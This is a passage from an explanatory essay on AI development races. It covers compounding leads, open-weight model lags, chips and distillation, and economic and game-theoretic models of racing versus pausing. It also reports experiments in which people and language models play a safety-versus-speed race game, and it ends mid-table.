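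That number is the amount by which the technology gap grows each year, whereas *a* is the rate at which the gap compounds. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A one-time increase in research speed would widen the gap steadily, but not faster and faster.

In the middle group of runs, the lead was growing, but after twenty years the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. Rich countries today often differ by more than that. More than a quarter of all runs fell into this group, so many of the leads that compound in the model would hardly matter within twenty years.

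Sytsma's model leaves out trade in AI services, and he assumes that copying doesn't get easier as the gap widens. He notes that if copying did get easier, some leads that grow without limit in the model would level off. He also assumes that AI's owners can control it and that it can replace people in every task, so the results don't apply while people still do important parts of the work.

### Can a follower stop the lead in time?

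Sytsma tested two policies that a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. Under what he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supplies, slows its research and makes it harder to expand. Under ecosystem containment, the follower limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within twenty years.

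| Policy | Strength | Technology reinforces itself | Technology does not reinforce itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When technology reinforces itself, even strong denial delays a hundredfold gap by only about 1.3 years on average. The delay is short in large part because the policy Sytsma chose is small. Strong denial lowers the parameter *a* by 0.06, but the average positive value of *a* is 0.25, so the lead keeps compounding in most runs. A policy that cut the leader's research more deeply might succeed, but a follower with a fifth of the leader's income may be unable to impose one.

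Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. When technology reinforces itself, strong denial works about a quarter of the time if it starts early, twice as often as when it starts at a fivefold gap. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker for the other routes, where strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and making denial stronger at the same fivefold gap triples its success rate. That result also rests on only about 80 runs.

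Sytsma's denial policy is a follower's attempt to stop a leader, but followers seldom control the supplies that the leader needs. In today's best-known restriction, the leader, the United States, limits sales of advanced AI chips to a follower, China.

### How fast rivals catch up today

Open-weight models, which their developers publish so that anyone with enough chips can run them, provide the clearest evidence of diffusion. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag from the day a publicly available closed model first achieved the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

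The lag between open models and the frontier shows no steady trend. It was 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Dborin's *Prediction* used a similar measure to forecast that an open model would match the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found a gap of three months.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index of capabilities, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of about half a year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that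 gap has roughly held.

The measured lag can depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. Results also conflict for Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind by Raschka's measure but, on the tests that SemiAnalysis combined, only closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had launched more than a year earlier.

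The leading closed developers are even closer to one another. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on Epoch AI's index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with an Anthropic model just below them. So a company that believes it is racing for a lasting lead has rivals only weeks or a few months away.

Rivals may be copying very quickly even if they stay a few months behind, because the leaders keep making new discoveries. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers might pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users, which would be an example of Sytsma's flywheel. Another Interconnects article describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep gaining the ability to do more valuable work. In either case, the lead would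 fade if the leaders stopped improving their models.

### Distillation and chips

One way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, including the steps of reasoning if it can see them. The developer doesn't have to steal the model or learn how its rival trained it. Forethought lists this among the reasons a leader that sells access to its AI would struggle to stop its capabilities from spreading. But a follower can't distill a model that nobody outside the company may use, and it still needs chips to train and run its own version.

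Chips have spread much less evenly than models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. No single American actor controls all of this compute, so the figure is more relevant to a race between states than to one between companies.

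A company can build a good model and still have too few chips to serve everyone who wants it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it was short of chips. It then planned to publish the model so that other companies could run it on their own chips. Publishing it could spread Moonshot's technology without closing the gap in compute, and much of the income might go to whoever owned the chips.

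American export controls are meant to preserve that gap by limiting how many advanced chips China can buy, but they can't stop its developers from reading papers or finding more efficient methods. DeepSeek trained R1 under these controls and seemed to match leading American models. The summary of Sytsma's study suggests that controls on advanced chips may be "necessary but not sufficient" for keeping a lead, because China could also gain an advantage by deploying AI widely and building infrastructure quickly.

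The sevenfold gap doesn't show that the American lead is compounding. The lead would compound if the United States used its income from AI to increase its advantage in chips. Bogaart and her colleagues find that the amount of new AI compute the world adds doubles every nine months, but the ratio between the two countries would stay the same if each kept its share. The gap could also have causes other than AI income, including the export controls.

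### The models nobody outside can see

All these lags are between models that the public can use. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in new hacking tests, but AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

The true lag is the gap between the two releases, plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower did. Suppose an open model is released three months after the closed model it matches. If the leader had used its model internally for four months before release and the follower had used its own for one, the true lag is six months. The correction can also shorten the lag. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but published its weights in November, so part of Raschka's 64 days was a delay in publication.

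Public models could become a worse guide to a developer's lead if the developer automated its research. It would then have a reason to keep its best model private, since rivals couldn't distil it and the chips needed to serve it to customers could be used for more research. The public frontier would move more slowly, so open models would appear to catch up even though the real lead might be growing. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was higher when it included unreleased models, which suggests the concern is already more than theoretical.

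Leading developers also have strong reasons to release their models. They are losing money, they have committed to buying huge amounts of compute, and a competitor with an almost equal model could take their customers. These pressures probably keep the part of their lead that they keep hidden fairly small for now. The pressures would weaken if a company could raise enough money without selling its best AI, or if a government paid for the work.

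If research sped up, the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in capability. On Epoch AI's index, a four-month lag currently equals about 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the leaders began to improve four times as fast and open-weight models stayed four months behind, the gap would widen to about 32 points. To keep it at 8, open-weight developers would have to cut their lag to one month.

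## When does a large prize make rivals race?

Leading developers are only months apart, and each may believe that whoever automates research first will keep most of the gains. How hard they race then depends on how much their chances improve with extra effort and what they give up to make that effort.

### A contest between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for gains worth V. The winner gets a share w and the loser gets the rest, so the prize, meaning the difference between their gains, is (2w − 1)V. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effort. If one puts in 30 units of effort and the other puts in 10, the first has a three-in-four chance of winning. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who described it in 1980.

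If a developer spends x and its rival spends y, one more unit of effort raises the developer's chance of winning by y/(x + y)². The developer keeps adding effort until this increase, multiplied by the prize, equals the one unit added. When both spend the same amount e, this means (2w − 1)V/(4e) = 1, so each spends (2w − 1)V/4. The table shows the result when V is 100.

| Winner's share | Prize | Effort by each developer | Expected gain for each, after effort |
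|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 60% | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| 80% | 60 | 15 | 35 |
| 100% | 100 | 25 | 25 |

The total is 100 in every row, so the whole increase in effort comes from the widening gap between first and second place.

Both developers would be better off if neither spent anything, since their chances of winning are even in every row. Real research is less wasteful than this, because it also produces useful technology.

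How hard developers race also depends on how much luck decides the winner. If the chance of winning depends on the square of effort, a small advantage in effort counts for more, and each developer spends 50 when the winner takes everything, which together uses up the entire 100. If the chance depends on the square root of effort, each spends only 12.5. So even a winner-take-most prize may cause little racing when effort has little effect on who wins.

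### Laggards who give up and rivals who stay close

Developers compete less hard when their abilities are unequal. Suppose the winner takes the whole prize of 100, but one developer has better automated researchers, which make each unit of its effort count nine times as much. Each developer now spends 9, instead of the 25 it would spend if they were equally able, and the stronger one wins 90 per cent of the time. The weaker one spends less because it has little chance of winning, and the stronger one can then spend less too.

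In patent-race models from the 1980s, firms watch each other's progress and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, trace this idea to a 1983 paper by Fudenberg and others and to work by Christopher Harris and John Vickers. A follower with no way to overtake can give up even when it is only slightly behind, but one that might leapfrog the leader, for instance through an unexpected breakthrough, has a reason to keep going. Competition is usually fiercest when the rivals are nearly level.

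When no one is clearly ahead, the prospect of a compounding lead makes first place more valuable and gives close rivals a reason to speed up. But once one developer has pulled ahead, the others may stop trying to catch up. They have more reason to continue than followers in a patent race, where the loser often gets nothing, because a developer in second place can still sell its models or use them itself.

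### Speed at the expense of safety

Racing harms only the racers in a Tullock contest, but it endangers everyone in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model, where teams get ahead by skimping on safety. That model is the starting point for much of the later work on AI races. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its rules. The team with the highest score for speed wins, and the winner's safety level determines the chance of a disaster that destroys everything the teams value.

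In a simple version, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, which runs from 0 to 1. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of μ/(n × enmity), up to the maximum of 1, where enmity is again how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead.

When μ is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If their enmity is 0.5, they choose full safety. With the same μ, five teams with an enmity of 1 choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. A larger μ makes the race safer, because differences in capability then mostly decide who wins and skimping on safety helps less.

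Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is almost level with a rival has a strong reason to cut corners. But in their model, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, each team chooses its safety level only once, so the model doesn't cover what would happen if teams watched their rivals and responded.

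The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that every developer ends up with a product and that the least cautious one determines the risk for everybody. A developer that is more careful than its rivals then falls behind without making anyone safer. All developers therefore end up equally reckless, and the one that cares most about winning limits how careful they can all be.

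In Polborn's model, the danger of the race depends heavily on how decisive a technical advantage is. If a slightly stronger product almost guarantees victory, developers drop all restraint, even if winning is worth only a tiny fraction of what they would lose in a catastrophe.

This assumes that developers weigh risks and rewards as they do in the model. Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk a bomb igniting the atmosphere. Compton later said he would not proceed if the chance of ignition was more than about three in a million. He had a rival and an enormous prize, yet he set a limit on the risk. But the physicists could not really calculate such a small probability, so the limit depended on trusting their theory.

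### Why rivals might race for a prize with negative expected value

A firm might join a race even if it would prefer that the race had never started. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of existential catastrophe. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

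Suppose two firms would each lose 100 in a catastrophe, and winning safely is worth 50. If one firm stays out while the other continues, the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent, so the firm that stays out has an expected payoff of −40. If it joins, the chance rises to 45 per cent, but it has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Its expected payoff is then 0.55 × 25 − 45, or about −31. Joining is therefore better than staying out, although both firms would get 0 if neither developed the technology.

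The argument depends on how much danger the extra competitor adds. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 60 per cent, the firm could expect −50 and would do better to stay out. A firm that says its rivals would build dangerous AI anyway therefore has to show that its own work adds little risk. The argument also requires a rival that will continue regardless. In the example, a firm that developed the technology alone could expect 0.6 × 50 − 40, or −10, so neither firm would want to start if it was confident that the other would not.

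*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result with a model in which firms choose when to invest. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", firms invest despite an expected loss. A greater shared risk makes this region larger, because a firm can't avoid the damage by holding back. Liability can deter a firm because the firm can avoid the penalty by holding back. But a court would struggle to collect damages after an existential catastrophe, so the threat of liability has to deter firms beforehand.

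These models give different results for the effect of adding competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more firms leads them to put less into safety and more into speed. In Polborn's earlier model, two rivals are the most dangerous number if the benefit of winning is much smaller than the harm from a catastrophe, because a small increase in recklessness is less likely to change who wins when there are more rivals. But if the benefit is greater than the harm, Polborn's formula implies that three rivals have a stronger incentive to be reckless than two.

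In the 2026 model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but with few competitors it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra money on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. In the same research, a cautious public project could also help by encouraging private firms to slow down.

### When firms would rather go second

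Danger can also make firms wait for another firm to take the risk. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two firms that can release a possibly unsafe AI now or test it first and decide later. An early release loses money on average but reveals whether the AI is safe, and the firm that releases first gets a larger share of the later market.

When this advantage is large and private testing works well, the firms may both release too early. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because if one firm's AI turns out to be safe, its rival's probably is too. The firm therefore expects strong competition later and gains more from an early lead. Sometimes each firm releases early only because it expects the other to, which the paper attributes to a fear of missing out.

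When private testing works poorly, similar technologies can have the opposite effect, because a firm can learn whether its own AI is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Both may then wait, even though they would earn more in total if both released early. As the danger grows, firms typically go from releasing too early to waiting too long. At very high risk, neither firm releases early, which is also what they would choose if they cooperated.

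Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can prevent further harm from an unsafe AI by withdrawing it. This assumption fits a faulty product better than an AI its developer can no longer control. A rival would also learn little by waiting if a developer kept its automated research private.

### How much slower would developers go under a common rule?

The economist Li Gan estimates the size of the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their compute to use for making AI more capable. They use another 5 per cent for safety and the rest to serve customers.

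A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a basic business, and one also wins a prize worth as much as the three basic businesses together. A developer that finishes a year before two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three finish together.

Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every developer to maximise their combined payoff. The table also shows what happens if only one cause of racing disappears, either the contest for the prize or each developer's tendency to count only its own third of the harm its speed could do.

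| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each developer counts the full harm, but the contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each developer counts a third of the harm | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, a common rule cuts capability research to less than a hundredth of its racing level, but takeoff takes only about four times as long. This is because available compute doubles every six months in the model, so a developer that starts slowly has far more chips later.

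Delay makes development safer in the model because safety research continues during it. A one-year delay cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If developers learned nothing from safety research, waiting would only expose them to dangerous AI for longer, and even a common rule would not slow them down. The case for pacing therefore depends on using the extra time for effective safety research.

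The developers race because each needs a much larger reduction in the total hazard to accept a month's delay than the common rule requires. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough, because waiting only makes the profits arrive later. A competing developer counts a third of the reduction, so it needs three times as much, or 0.75 per cent. It also risks losing the prize to a rival that doesn't wait, which adds 7.5 per cent to the reduction it needs. Gan gets this figure by multiplying the sensitivity of the odds to a month's delay (0.075) by the number of rivals (2) and the prize's share of the total value (0.5). The competing developer therefore needs a reduction of 8.25 per cent, about 33 times what the common rule requires.

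The race is riskier than the common rule because developers compete for the prize and because they ignore two thirds of the harm. The contest's share of this added risk depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91 per cent of the added risk, but if developers already count the full harm, removing the contest eliminates only 39 per cent of the original amount. The average is 65 per cent. The two causes strengthen each other, since a developer that ignores much of the harm is more willing to take risks for the prize.

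The model shows how strong a contest would have to be to produce this particular race, so these percentages don't measure how strong the contest is in reality. The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The contest had to account for whatever speed the other causes couldn't explain.

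Changing that strength has a large effect. If the contest is half as sensitive to arrival dates, developers spend 8 per cent of their compute on capability research, takeoff lasts 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 49 per cent. If it is twice as sensitive, they spend all the compute left after safety on capability research, takeoff lasts under 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 per cent. When Gan refits the model to a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe in the race, the contest's average share of the added risk falls from 65 to 44 per cent. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race.

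In the main version of the model, developers race faster when there are more of them. Two developers spend 11 per cent of their compute on capability research, three spend 50 per cent, and four spend 95 per cent, the limit. Each newcomer brings its own compute, whereas in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms divide a fixed stock. If each newcomer also adds its own danger, each developer may slow down as the number of developers grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

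### Sharing discoveries, slowing alone and spending more on safety

In Gan's model, the incentive to race disappears if every developer publishes its discoveries immediately. Nobody can get ahead, because each developer's research moves all of them forward together. Each developer must also weigh the full danger its discoveries create for the group against its own share of the benefit. All three developers therefore choose the slow pace that a common rule would set.

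A delay in sharing would bring back part of the contest. If a lead matters as much as Gan assumes, being three months ahead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.25. Today's open-weight models also fall short of full sharing, because a developer can publish a finished model without revealing how the model was made. Developers could also keep their best research private, and publishing everything would help foreign rivals that had not agreed to share.

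A leader can also share some discoveries in exchange for a follower's agreement not to pursue a dangerous technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe such a pact, which needs no outside enforcement. But when first place is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

A developer that slows down alone achieves much less. If one of Gan's three developers adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. With a smaller prize, rivals could even speed up in response to a slight slowdown. In a more hopeful model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a believable promise by one firm to move more cautiously can lead competitors to slow down and leave everyone better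 off.

For a promise of restraint to work, developers must also keep it when they could gain by breaking it. In Gan's model, each developer would gain by secretly going faster than the coordinated pace. Developers in that model choose one pace and stick to it, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds equilibria in which firms hold back when they can respond to each other over time.

More safety research helps in Gan's model, but developers respond by racing harder. If each developer raises safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute, it also raises capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, taking the extra compute from customer services. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would be about 4 per cent if developers did the same amount of safety research under a common rule on speed. The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed,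 so it would not slow this race.

The model probably overstates how freely developers could move compute away from customers, because it counts only the value they have at the end of takeoff and leaves out revenue along the way. Real developers need that revenue to cover losses and pay for chips. This need could slow the race by keeping compute in use for customers, or speed it up because customers may prefer the developer with the best AI system.

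### How people play a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

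The player with the most steps won a bonus of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split it. Only a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs, from the second round onwards.

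| Maximum chance of a setback | Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |
| All groups | 338 | 58.4% |

Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference, although the researchers had predicted that it would make players more careful. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. People in the 10 per cent group chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but the researchers added this group after seeing the first results.

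The rules may explain part of this, because a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat an opponent who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. The player could expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. So even the group facing the highest risk had a strong reason to get slightly ahead.

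The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous choice. Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it, after adjusting for the player's own last choice and position in the race. Players may have been copying, retaliating or trying not to fall behind. The analysis can't establish which, or even that the opponent's choice caused theirs, because each choice also depended on what had happened earlier in the game.

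The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was ahead seemed less likely to switch to Unsafe. But this result was statistically significant only when the analysis included the player's first choice in the game (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 without it). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Position is also hard to separate from past behaviour, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

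We can learn little from the experiment about whether a larger prize makes people race, because the bonus was the same in every group and everyone had a rival. To test that, researchers would have to vary the gap between what first and second place earn, and have some people play alone. The risk was also private, because the loser of the race kept their earnings, whereas in the models of shared catastrophe a reckless winner can ruin everyone. A game of about nine rounds played for a few pounds can't reproduce the pressures on a company's directors, who have to answer to employees, investors and governments.

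### How language models play it

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. They compared the first five rounds of 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with the first five rounds of 340 sequences from people.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
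| People | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but apparently for different reasons. The opponent's previous choice was the best predictor of what people chose, but it was little help in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's choices. Most of the models were also much more uniform than people, some of whom were cautious throughout while others were aggressive from the start.

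The researchers ran another 180 races with three to five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84 and 87 per cent of the time. These figures don't settle the theoretical dispute about the number of competitors, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

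Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33 per cent of cases when it was in last place and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. But when the instructions described its company's executive as willing to take risks, players in the lead chose Unsafe more often than those in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect the pattern reversed because the players that took the most risks had moved into the lead.

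A model may also make a sensible-looking choice without understanding the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. The researchers did not report the same full test for the seven models in the main comparison, so some of those models' choices may reflect the wording of the instructions more than any strategy.

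In the models that the researchers tested for the effect of wording, changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a company delegated its plans to such a model, the instructions it gave the model could matter more than the company's position in the race.

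## When would self-interested rivals slow down?

When developers can watch each other and change speed, one can slow down and see whether its rival does the same. Most of the models so far leave out this option. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, works out when that option could lead two profit-seeking firms to hold back without a government forcing them.

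### Racing and pacing

Each firm in the model picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as it can go), and can change it at any time. Safety, which includes things like research on controlling AI and society's preparations for it, advances at a fixed speed g that is below 1. The firms are in no danger while neither is ahead of safety. Once the more capable firm gets ahead, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Even after a pause begins, the danger lasts until safety catches up.

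A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Suppose α is 0.5 a year, β is 0.3 a year, and safety advances at a rate g of 0.5, which is half the firms' full speed. If both firms go at full speed, each firm's profit grows by 20 per cent a year, since its own progress adds 50 points and its rival's takes away 30. If both stay level with safety, each firm's profit grows by 10 per cent a year without any danger.

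Racing therefore adds 10 points of growth but exposes the firms to the hazard. If the hazard is the same however far the firms are ahead of safety, they do equally well by racing or pacing when the hazard is 0.10, or roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster a year. In general, this break-even hazard is (1 − g)(α − β).

A firm following the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on its position. A firm behind its rival races to catch up. A firm ahead of its rival may race a little further, but then it waits for safety or its rival to catch up, unless safety is so far behind that the firm would lose too much by waiting. Two firms that are level advance as fast as safety does, and if they are slightly ahead of safety, they pause until it catches up.

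### Why racing can persist when pacing pays better

As in the prisoner's dilemma, rivals may race even when both would gain from pacing. Pacing can still hold because each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. A firm that speeds up gains no lasting lead, since its rival starts racing too. It is therefore choosing between joint pacing and joint racing, and once the hazard reaches 0.10, it has no reason to start racing.

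Pacing and racing are then both equilibria. A firm whose rival will race regardless can't get both to pace by slowing down alone. If it is slightly ahead of such a rival and level with safety, staying level with safety avoids the hazard but gives up half of what its own progress would add to its profit, or 25 points of growth a year. It therefore prefers to race unless the hazard exceeds 0.25, which is (1 − g)α. Above that level, it prefers to ease off even though its rival is catching up, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

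The table shows what each firm earns per dollar of its initial yearly profit if it discounts future profits at 30 per cent a year. The last column is for a version of the model in which firms can hide their progress for a while.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Which strategies are equilibria | Longest concealment at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing | Pacing never holds |
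| 0.12 | 5.0 | 4.5 | Racing and pacing | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing and pacing | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 3.3 | Racing and pacing | 4.6 years |
| 0.30 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Pacing | Any length |

Below 0.10, pacing fails because either firm can guarantee itself at least the payoff it would get if both raced by going at full speed. Between 0.10 and 0.25, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Two chief executives described preferences of this kind in January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

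Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth by keeping level with safety. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.04, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at hazards above 0.10.

Whether firms slow down also depends on where they start. With g back at 0.5 and a hazard of 0.15, two firms that are level with each other but already ahead of safety would pause only if safety could catch up within about a year. In a longer pause, they would stay in danger and lose so much growth that they would do better to race on. So firms that would pace from a safe starting point may race if they begin too far ahead of safety.

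The firms in this model know the hazard, can't speed up progress on safety, and consider only their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to slow down.

### What happens when firms hide their progress

In the version with concealment, a model earns profits and creates danger only after its release, which is also when the rival learns about it. A firm can therefore race in secret for the whole delay before release. Once the rival notices and starts racing too, both move at the same speed, so the firm keeps its lead. If the delay is a year and g is 0.5, the lead equals half a year of full-speed progress.

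The longer firms can hide their work, the more they gain by cheating, so pacing holds only at a higher hazard. At a hazard of 0.12, it breaks down once firms can hide their work for more than about eight months. At 0.20, they would have to hide it for more than four and a half years. These numbers are only illustrative, but secrecy seems to weaken pacing most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Independent evaluators who reported on unreleased models would shorten the time that work stays hidden.

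Any concealment also allows both firms to keep racing at every level of hazard. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses a weaker test of equilibrium here, which requires only that neither firm would gain by changing its plan at the start. Joint racing passes this test because a firm whose rival is certain to race gains nothing by slowing down, since the rival's progress alone would create the danger.

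### How much trust does it take to stop?

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh study this in a model where stopping is permanent and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. Each firm is either rational or a type that never stops, and neither knows the other's type. News that a firm has stopped reaches its rival after a random delay.

In the paper's numerical example, the hazard is so high that a disaster would come after a year on average. Each firm gets 10 if both stop now, about 1.2 if both race until disaster, and about 0.7 if it stops and its rival never does. When news takes two years to arrive on average, a small amount of trust can be enough for the firms to stop, because they have little left to lose by stopping. If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 per cent chance that the other is rational, both race until disaster. Between 9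 and 17 per cent, they may either stop immediately or never stop. Above 17 per cent, two rational firms become less and less likely to race forever as trust rises.

A modest improvement in monitoring could make restraint harder, even though a large one would make it easier. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 8 per cent. If news of whether a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, the firms can agree to stop at the same moment. If it arrives somewhat faster, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped, so the agreement fails. Once the average delay is less than about seven months, a firm can stop first and rely on a rational rival to follow.

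### When would a country prefer a moratorium?

Whether a country slows down also depends on how much it would lose by coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so W is the winner's advantage. Both countries lose C in a catastrophe, and C can be greater than 1. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

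In this model, one country still wins when both pause. A pause therefore means developing superintelligence more slowly, with full attention to safety, rather than giving it up for good.

Suppose the countries are equally capable. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82 per cent at the level of uncertainty in Roussel and colleagues' main case. With W and C both at 1, a country that races alone expects a payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57, compared with 0.50 if it pauses too. The table gives one country's payoff for this case and three others.

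| Choices | W = 0.1, C = 1 | W = 1, C = 1 | W = 1, C = 3 | W = 1, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
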